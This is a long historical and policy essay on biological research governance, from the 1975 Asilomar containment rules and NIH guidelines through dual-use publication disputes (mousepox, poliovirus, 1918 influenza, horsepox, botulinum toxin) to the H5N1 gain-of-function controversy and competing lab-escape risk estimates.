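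The participants chose to let most experiments go ahead behind barriers that would be strong at first and could be weakened as people learned more. In their summary of the meeting, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high, and said the level should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected the first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive". They also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

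Asilomar's most original idea was biological containment. Besides keeping bacteria inside the laboratory, scientists could breed strains that would die outside it. The participants agreed to share this safety technology freely with anyone who wanted it.

The NIH issued detailed guidelines based on these principles on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (National Institutes of Health, 1976) and set four levels of physical containment. P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets, and P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

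Biological containment had three levels. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to alter the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 bacteria had to meet the same standard in further tests, including tests in animals.

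Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the combinations required for "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists cut up all of an organism's DNA and copy the unsorted pieces. Some of them are:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
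| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

Experiments with primate DNA had the strictest requirements because primate genes might work in the human body and primate tissue might contain hidden viruses that infect people. The requirements were loosest for DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli*, since those combinations had probably already occurred in nature. Using a purified piece of DNA with no known harmful genes lowered the requirements by one step.

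Each of the two kinds of barrier was meant to limit the harm if the other failed. Singer expected a laboratory accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 EK2 bacteria escaped and each had a one-in-100-million chance of survival, only about one such accident in 100,000 would leave a survivor. That calculation holds only if the strain behaves the same way outside the laboratory as it did in tests, and Berg and colleagues had admitted in 1975 that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the wild.

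The guidelines also prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release into the environment of any organism with recombinant DNA. But they were not law. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the first version bound only research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies later adopted the guidelines, while private companies remained free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, according to Talbot, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

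### The dispute in Cambridge

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for this research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of it. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the council voted 5–4 at a second hearing in July for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium to six months.

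The council also appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. Talbot says that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at first. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The council agreed 9–0 in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required EK2 bacteria in every P3 experiment, banned experiments that needed stricter containment, and required institutions to check their workers' guts for escaped bacteria. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

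Scientists hoped their caution would reassure the public, but it also alarmed people in Cambridge. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped the city regulate private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign that something must be wrong. The residents' board seems to have done more to settle the matter than the scientists' restraint did. Cambridge now has 130 biotechnology companies with permits for biological research, and the city's environmental health director thinks its clear rules helped attract the early ones.

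### Testing the fear

Some reassuring evidence came before the guidelines. When people swallowed K-12, it passed through them without settling in the gut. Singer describes a person who swallowed a very large dose of lambda, a virus that scientists used to carry genes into bacteria, and none of it turned up in the faeces. But K-12 survived passage through the body, so it could in theory pass a gene to the bacteria living there. In laboratory tests with suitable plasmids, this happened extremely rarely.

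In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease and other fields reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that the E. coli strain K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease.

In 1979, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH published the best-known direct test of the Berg letter's fear about animal viruses. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice but apparently not people, into weakened *E. coli*. They then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of these mice caught polyoma. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did cause infections when the researchers purified and injected them, but far less readily than the virus itself. The experiment was good evidence against the feared route from gut bacteria to infection, but it could not show that every virus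 or toxin gene would be equally safe.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978. It lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted the least worrying ones, and put more people from outside science on its committees. Anyone could now propose a change, and the NIH revised the rules about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more kinds of experiment. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

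### Cheap insurance or needless delay?

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, think the fears were "greatly overstated" but still call Asilomar a remarkable success. They say scientists proceeded carefully while they knew little about the risks, relaxed the rules as they learned more, and went on to produce insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. The National Library of Medicine says that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly and that common rules helped the research afterwards.

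The opposing view, which Watson already held in 1975, is that the restrictions delayed useful research over a danger that barely existed. The lack of any disaster doesn't show which view is right, because either harmless experiments or effective containment could explain it.

The period after the NIH relaxed the rules is more informative. If the barriers had been preventing frequent accidents, harm should have become visible as they were relaxed and the number of experiments grew. A million independent trials without harm would make a rate of harm above about three in a million unlikely, provided that people would have noticed it. Many real clones carry similar genes, so they are not independent trials, but the record strongly suggests that ordinary work with K-12 was safe. It provides much less information about the most dangerous experiments, because the rules restricted them.

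Nobody had this evidence in 1974. Before the Asilomar meeting, the biologist Sydney Brenner warned that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious". An escaped organism might have been impossible to recall, but scientists could end the moratorium whenever they chose, and it lasted only seven months. Bacteria were making the hormone somatostatin by 1977 and human insulin by 1979, so any delay the pause itself caused to medicine was probably short.

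The later restrictions are harder to defend. When Singer wrote in January 1977, no EK3 strain existed, so scientists could do shotgun experiments with human DNA only in the few P4 laboratories. After the Falmouth workshop, the NIH took another 18 months to relax its rules, partly because it held hearings and invited public comment. The Cambridge dispute led Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist who later developed important methods for isolating genes, to move his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York, according to Gizmodo. Nobody can know how many experiments other scientists decided not to attempt.

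On balance, the original pause seems reasonable because it gave people time to think. The 1976 guidelines probably stayed strict for longer than the evidence justified, though some of that delay allowed for a public process that made the final rules easier to accept.

### What the meeting left out

Discussion at Asilomar was mainly about laboratory accidents. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), says that the organisers excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and that the meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends". According to Inf'OGM (2025), the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer similarly complained in 1975 that the meeting should have asked whether the work would lead to the genetic engineering of plants, animals and eventually people.

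Participants hardly discussed money either. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly moved to patent a key technique. If this had come out at the time, outsiders could easily have concluded that the scientists wanted to write their own rules to get rich.

The most serious omission was deliberate use as a weapon. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the question. The treaty, whose signatories included the Soviet Union, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect a month after Asilomar.

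Before the Asilomar meeting, the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme called FERMENT to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. Members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the weapons work, according to Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Much of that work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview of the programme, estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. Together with the older military sites, it could produce hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, puts the whole system at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large testing site.

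The Asilomar rules could not have prevented this. They depended on scientists wanting to avoid releasing a dangerous organism, but scientists in a weapons programme are trying to make one. The NIH could withhold grants from people who broke its guidelines, but Soviet military scientists did not need its grants. Even the treaty had no system of inspection. In 1980 its members agreed that it also covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, but the Soviet programme continued.

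It is difficult to say how much open publication helped the Soviet Union. Its leaders built the programme around newly discovered biotechnology, which suggests that published methods helped. But a state with thousands of scientists might have worked out the methods itself, and keeping them secret would also have held back the medical work. The Soviet Union prepared, on a vast scale, the worst misuse that critics of Asilomar could have feared, but Imperiale and Casadevall point out that in the treaty's first 50 years there was no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent.

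### The view from 2025

About 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They included ethicists, activists, artists and many young researchers, whereas nearly everyone at the first meeting had been a white male scientist. They produced 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the participants, and did not try to agree on one set of rules. One entreaty condemned biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had not discussed. Others dealt with newer techniques, including mirror life, which some researchers want to keep anyone from creating.

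In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) objects to the original meeting's reputation as a model of scientists governing themselves. Hurlbut argues that self-regulation may protect scientific autonomy in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". The events in Cambridge give this some support, since residents became less suspicious once they had a say in the decision.

Michael Imperiale defends Asilomar's record but doubts that scientists could repeat it. He told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, which made it possible to keep things more or less under control. The tools have since become cheap and widely available, and he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how to use them.

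## Dangerous virus research published in full, and one sequence withheld

The Asilomar rules dealt with organisms that might escape from a laboratory. From 2001 onwards, biologists and security experts argued more about published results, which physical containment cannot control. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that information is increasingly a greater security concern than physical materials, although most biosecurity work still focuses on materials.

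### Mousepox and poliovirus

In early 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their Australian colleagues published an unwelcome result from research on controlling plagues of mice. They had given mousepox, a virus that does not infect people, a gene that affects the immune system. The altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Critics feared that somebody could use the same idea to make smallpox, a close relative, resistant to its vaccine.

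According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had told two review committees that a lethal virus might result, but thought it unlikely. Neither committee raised concerns beyond routine containment. Another group at the same institution later wrote that the outcome could have been predicted.

Before publishing, the researchers consulted two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The Australian government did not object either, because it found no breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. That test was easy to pass because the treaty permits research with a peaceful purpose. The main argument for publication was that another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

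Nobody has traced any misuse to the paper. Some experts credit it with showing that a vaccine alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus, which prompted work on drugs. The United States approved its first smallpox drug in 2018, but the anthrax letters of October 2001 had given the government ample reason to fund such research even without the paper.

In 2002, Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, at Stony Brook in New York, reported in the journal *Science* that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without using any natural virus. The paper went through peer review when journals had no settled procedure for judging security risks. The geneticist Craig Venter called it irresponsible to make a human pathogen this way, and others thought it was a stunt. Wimmer defended it as a warning that health authorities could not assume an eradicated virus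 was gone for good.

Polio was not an attractive weapon, since most people had been vaccinated and the natural virus still existed. No misuse is known. In 2008, members of Wimmer's laboratory reported using the technique to make synthetic, weakened polioviruses that protected mice, a possible route to new vaccines. The more lasting consequence was that locking up every sample of a virus no longer guarantees control of it once its sequence is public.

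### The Fink report and the 1918 influenza virus

A US National Research Council committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a system for catching such cases earlier. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, listed seven types of experiment that should need approval in advance. They included making a microbe more lethal and making a vaccine ineffective, both of which the mousepox researchers had done. The committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA research at about 400 American institutions would review the proposed experiments. The report left decisions about publication mainly to scientists and journals.

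The report also called for a national board of experts, and the government chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004. The board could only give advice. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) write in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the subject was still largely ignored until a dispute over bird flu papers began in 2011.

The board's first important case was the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people. In 2005, a team led by Jeffery Taubenberger finished sequencing its genome from victims' preserved tissue, and Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the sequence to reconstruct the virus. The reconstructed virus was far more lethal to mice than ordinary human influenza, and several of its genes contributed to that lethality. Shortly before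 the papers on this work were published, the government asked the board to review them, and the board unanimously supported printing them in full.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy responded in *The New York Times* that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon. It was also reasonable to fear an accident, because an old strain of influenza had returned in 1977. *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, a 2022 review, attributes that epidemic to either Soviet vaccine trials or a laboratory escape.

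The researchers expected their work to help doctors recognise dangerous strains and test treatments, and it partly did. In 2010, Medina and colleagues reported that the vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic protected mice from the 1918 virus. They could not have tested this directly without the reconstructed virus. The finding suggests many people now have some protection, so the published genome may be less dangerous than it was in 2005. No attack or escape has been traced to it.

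### Horsepox and the one willing journal

David Evans and Ryan Noyce, of the University of Alberta, made horsepox virus from commercially supplied DNA in 2016, and *PLOS ONE* published their account in January 2018. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox was the largest virus anyone had assembled. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accept that any method that works for horsepox could also be used for smallpox.

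*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) explains why this alarmed people. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, hardly anyone is now immune, and only two laboratories in the world are allowed to hold the virus. A group that could make its own would bypass that restriction.

Experts disagreed about how much the paper would help such a group. Grant McFadden, a poxvirus specialist who chaired the journal's security review, thought the technical advance was fairly minor. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization (WHO), said the paper described things he would not have known how to do. Noyce and Evans replied that the best scientists don't need a blueprint and that most other people couldn't follow one. Their reply leaves out scientists who could follow the paper but could not have worked everything out themselves.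 In Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, publication matters most for this group.

Many people reviewed the project, but usually for laboratory safety or legality. The university's biosafety officers approved it, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper before publication. Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee learned of the finished virus only in November 2016. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), a couple of journals rejected the paper, at least one of them mentioning security. McFadden's committee discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and approved it without consulting outside security experts. Critics wrote to ask the journal to at least withhold some details, without success. As Inglesby points out, a paper needs only one journal to accept it, however many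 refuse, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

The claimed benefit was also doubtful. Evans and his colleagues wrote that the only known natural specimen was unavailable, but NPR found that the CDC had one and would have shared it for research. Evans had known of it since 2014 and feared that old restrictions on its use might make a vaccine harder to sell. The head of Tonix said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known about the CDC's specimen. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, judged the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker still. In 2019 the United States approved a different and safer smallpox vaccine, which health services used in the 2022 mpox outbreak.

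No known misuse has followed from the horsepox paper, but of the four decisions to publish in full, this one is the hardest to justify. Esvelt (2018) suggests in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that, with earlier advice, the team could have preserved most of the benefit by testing the vaccine without publishing how it obtained the virus, or by demonstrating the method on a virus with no deadly relative. Esvelt also blames the news coverage, which explained the implications to people who would never have read the paper. The critics therefore faced a dilemma, because campaigning publicly against a dangerous paper also draws attention to it.

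### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health announced that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, in a sample from a sick baby. It was apparently the first new type in over 40 years, and their tests indicated that existing antitoxins did not work against it. According to Scientific American, *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them leave out the toxin's genetic sequence and planned to add it once somebody had made an antitoxin.

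In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) praised the decision to withhold the sequence. They knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had withheld such data for security reasons. But they asked how other scientists would get the sequence to check the finding and develop a treatment.

Other scientists had already been trying to get the bacterium for two years. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that the CDC first asked for it in 2011 so it could test the antitoxins in the national stockpile. Officials from several agencies repeated the request at a meeting in May 2012, but the CDC did not receive the bacterium until January 2014. The state health department had told reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld, but later admitted that this was untrue.

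Less than a year after getting the bacterium, the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked, according to NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP's *Study* that the Californian team had used an older antitoxin that may have been weaker, though she called this a guess. Government scientists published the sequence in December 2014.

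Secrecy clearly slowed the correction. If the CDC had received the bacterium in 2011 and worked at the same speed, it would have had the answer before the alarming papers appeared. Two outside specialists, Andreas Rummel and Eric Johnson, doubted that the toxin was really a new type, but they could not check without the sequence or the bacterium. Rummel also pointed out that diagnostic laboratories could not test patients for the toxin. The delay would have done the most harm if Arnon had been right, because work on a new antitoxin would have started more than two years late.

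Most of this delay came from refusing to share the bacterium with vetted laboratories. The journal could have withheld the sequence from the public even if those laboratories had received the bacterium. Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity advisory board, supported keeping the sequence from the public at first, but thought it could have gone to qualified researchers under confidential agreements. A reviewer of the original paper also supported withholding it at first, and wanted the journal to publish everything after a year or two. The case is good evidence against letting one discoverer decide who may check a result, but weaker evidence for immediate release to everyone.

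### The coronavirus genome

The release of the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows how valuable immediate publication can be. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a patient's sample on 3 January 2020. He and his team sequenced the virus in under 40 hours, according to Fortune's *How an overlooked scientific feat led to the rapid development* (2020). In 2003, researchers had taken months to sequence the related SARS virus.

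The Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish such results without permission. On 10 January, Zhang's Australian colleague Edward Holmes nevertheless posted the sequence on a public website under the title *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory soon afterwards. Other laboratories released four more sequences on 12 January. The American company Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine by 13 January without needing a sample of the virus, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

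In 2022, Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, an average of about 39,000 a day. If each day's delay in releasing the sequence had delayed every vaccination by a day, roughly that many more people would have died per day of delay. In practice, some of the lost time might have been made up later, and the other laboratories might have published the sequence soon anyway.

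The sequence gave attackers very little, because the virus was already spreading from person to person, but defenders could use it at once to make tests and vaccines. A published method for recreating smallpox would do almost the opposite. It would help attackers more, because the disease no longer exists, and defenders less, because governments already hold vaccines against it. The success of January 2020 is therefore a strong argument for publishing the genomes of new epidemic viruses quickly, but it is weak evidence on whether to publish ways of recreating extinct ones.

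### Why the lack of an attack is weak evidence

No publicly known attack has used any of these findings. Supporters of open publication can fairly cite this record, but it is weak evidence, because it would look much the same if the danger were serious. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a dangerous result creates a small, constant chance of a major attack each year.

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of no attack in the first 25 years | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
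|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 10% |
| 1% | 78% | 63% |
| 5% | 28% | 99% |

Even if the chance of an attack were 1% a year, there would probably have been none from 2001 to 2026. If an attack would kill ten million people, that chance means an average of 100,000 deaths a year. The horsepox paper is much newer, and at the same rate there would be a 92% chance that it led to no attack in its first eight years.

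The good record of recombinant DNA was more informative than the record of biological attacks, which are much rarer, because any of a huge number of experiments could have revealed a common hazard. The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Dual-use decision making*, and there have been few comparable attacks since. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the few people already vetted, and restricting publication would not have stopped him.

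The yearly chance is also likely to change. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of making genes fell about 250-fold in ten years, so a paper that only a well-equipped laboratory could use at first may later help many more people. Screening DNA orders can work against this trend, as can better vaccines and treatments. Investigators also might not know which papers an attacker had read. Lewis and colleagues cite two cases in which public information encouraged a weapons programme, but neither involved a scientific paper. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons useful, and it developed its own and used them in the Second World War. American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

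The absence of harm so far is as compatible with serious danger as with almost none, so the decision to publish has to rest mainly on other evidence. Lewis and colleagues start with the worst plausible outcome. For the botulinum toxin, they thought this was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, because even lethal toxins are hard to spread widely. They therefore thought faster testing probably justified at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst plausible outcome was a smallpox epidemic that vaccines could not stop, so they would require a much stronger reason to publish.

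## The H5N1 papers and the pauses on gain-of-function research

Most reviewers of the virus papers from 2001 to 2018 saw them only after the laboratory work was complete, and the same happened with two bird flu papers in 2011. The dispute over whether to publish those two papers grew into an argument over whether governments should pay for such experiments at all.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines gain-of-function research as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect new hosts. Scientists do this research to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch find the term too broad, because many harmless experiments also give an organism a new function.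 They are concerned about the small share of work that creates potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes that would probably be dangerous to people and spread easily among them.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, though doctors may have missed many mild cases. It rarely passed from one person to another, and experts disagreed about whether that would change. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two groups set out to learn whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals and to find genetic warning signs that health authorities could look for. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both made viruses that could travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Lewis and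 colleagues date the start of the controversy to September 2011, when Fouchier described his group's work at a conference in Malta.

### From redaction to full publication

The US biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) reviewed both papers that autumn. In December it advised the journals to print the conclusions, including that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic, but leave out details that someone could use to make and release such a virus. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, the board planned to give the full version only to selected scientists.

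Early in 2012, influenza researchers from several countries announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They kept extending it, and it lasted about a year.

At a WHO meeting on the papers in February, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and explained their findings. The participants favoured publishing everything after a delay. Fouchier told Scientific American that he was "pleasantly surprised" by how far they agreed (*Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*).

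The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority now thought that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term. They had also seen new data suggesting that knowledge of particular mutations could improve the monitoring of wild viruses.

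The six dissenters thought the altered virus in Fouchier's paper was as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, and that the paper gave immediate help to anyone who wanted to make it. They also doubted the paper's benefits, because health authorities had no way to spot a highly transmissible influenza virus in real time before it spread, and a list of laboratory mutations might distract them from natural ones that mattered more.

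Later evidence partly supported the dissenters on the second point. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby report that key mutations from the two experiments did not reliably have the same effect even in other H5N1 viruses. Nobody had identified a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic began.

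The NIH, which had helped fund the research, accepted the board's advice on 20 April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*. The government soon let him send it, and both papers had been published by the end of June.

### Why nobody could run a list of approved readers

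The board's original plan was a form of vetted access that in principle offered most of the benefit of publication at less risk. But in March the board still saw "a pressing need for an effective and feasible mechanism" for sharing sensitive findings this way. It mentioned complex questions, many of them legal, and the Dutch case illustrates one. Export rules generally exempt openly published science, but a government may require a licence before a scientist sends unpublished details abroad. Sharing the details redacted from a paper could therefore require a licence for each foreign recipient, even one trying to control an outbreak.

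Someone would also have had to choose who could see the details. Health officials in every country with infected poultry had a reasonable claim to them, but each additional recipient made a leak more likely. The board also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information that could protect them, and would become less willing to cooperate on influenza.

The board had no working system for vetted access, so it had to choose between publishing the details and denying them to people who might use them for protection. Its reversal is weak evidence against vetted access in general, because nobody had set up a way to try it. The members agreed that reviewers should identify such problems early in a project, since they have few good options once the manuscript is finished.

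### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

Influenza researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013. The US government issued new rules the next month, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. To receive federal money, a project of this kind had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and the virus it made had to be one that could plausibly evolve in nature. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson's objection that the researchers had decided for themselves when to resume, without waiting for the views of funders, governments and international bodies.

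The field then grew. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that twenty-two virologists announced that they wanted to do similar work on H7N9, another deadly bird flu. ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen* recounts that a Chinese team combined H5N1 with the virus behind the 2009 pandemic, and that Lord May, a former president of the Royal Society, called the work "appallingly irresponsible".

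In the summer of 2014, a series of accidents at American government laboratories drew attention to the risk of pathogens escaping. The CDC announced in June that dozens of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax. The CDC also disclosed that one of its influenza laboratories had sent the Department of Agriculture a sample contaminated with H5N1. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they happened at some of the country's leading institutions. On 14 July, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group warned that a similar mistake with a newly made virus could be far worse.

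In October, the White House announced a pause on new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, through the respiratory route. (MERS is a severe coronavirus disease.) Scientists could still study natural strains unless their tests were likely to have the same result. The government could only ask researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The NIH identified about 18 projects that might be covered, and later allowed roughly half of them to continue.

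### Two estimates of the risk of escape

During the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby published a rough estimate of the danger, and Fouchier replied with one that differed from theirs by a factor of about 40 million.

Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at American laboratories of biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one worker infected with a transmissible influenza virus would start a global outbreak at 5 to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

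They assume that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38% of seven billion people and kill between 1 and 60% of those infected, which gives between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. They print a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million seems to be a slip, since their other results fit a figure close to 17 million. They conclude that each laboratory-year would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average.

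In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) starts from the same accident records and adjusts them for conditions in his laboratory, where ten people had access to the virus.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and the rate should be per worker | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective clothing, training and working in pairs | 10 |
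| Vaccination of staff against H5N1 | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine after any possible exposure | 100 |
| The virus had adapted to ferrets and would spread less well in people | 2 |

Together these steps divide the risk by about 40 million. Fouchier concludes that an infection in his laboratory would spread to another person less than once in 33 billion years. He also thinks the death toll would be much lower than his critics assume, partly because no ferret that caught the virus through the air died.

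The first adjustment is weaker than it looks. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly less than their original 0.2%. High-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan had had accidental infections, and many others probably went unreported. Lipsitch and Inglesby also object to counting everyone with access as a full-time worker. Records of hours worked at one NIH institute suggest about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year.

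A larger problem is that Fouchier multiplies the safeguards as if each would fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. He calculates that together they cut the risk by a factor of 500 (5 × 100). But if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, neither measure is used in those cases, so together they cut the risk only about tenfold, and the final estimate is about 50 times higher. He also lists vaccination and drugs twice, first as preventing infection and then as reducing the amount of virus a sick worker sheds. Finally, he openly assumes a tenfold benefit from cabinets and training, which nobody had measured.

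The chain also leaves out other kinds of accidents. One critic, in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015), cites the contaminated CDC shipment as a reminder of human error. Vaccines and quarantine rules in one laboratory don't protect people in another who don't know they have received the virus. Mistakes like this surely happen more often than once in 33 billion years, so Fouchier's figure can't be a realistic estimate of the total risk.

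Fouchier's criticism of the other estimate still has some merit. Ordinary level 3 laboratories often handle viruses in open-fronted cabinets, so it is reasonable to expect fewer infections where workers use airtight ones. Lipsitch and Inglesby list extra precautions as a reason their own numbers may be too high. Fouchier also argued in a later reply (2015) that many of the objections apply equally to research on natural pathogens, which hardly anyone wants to stop.

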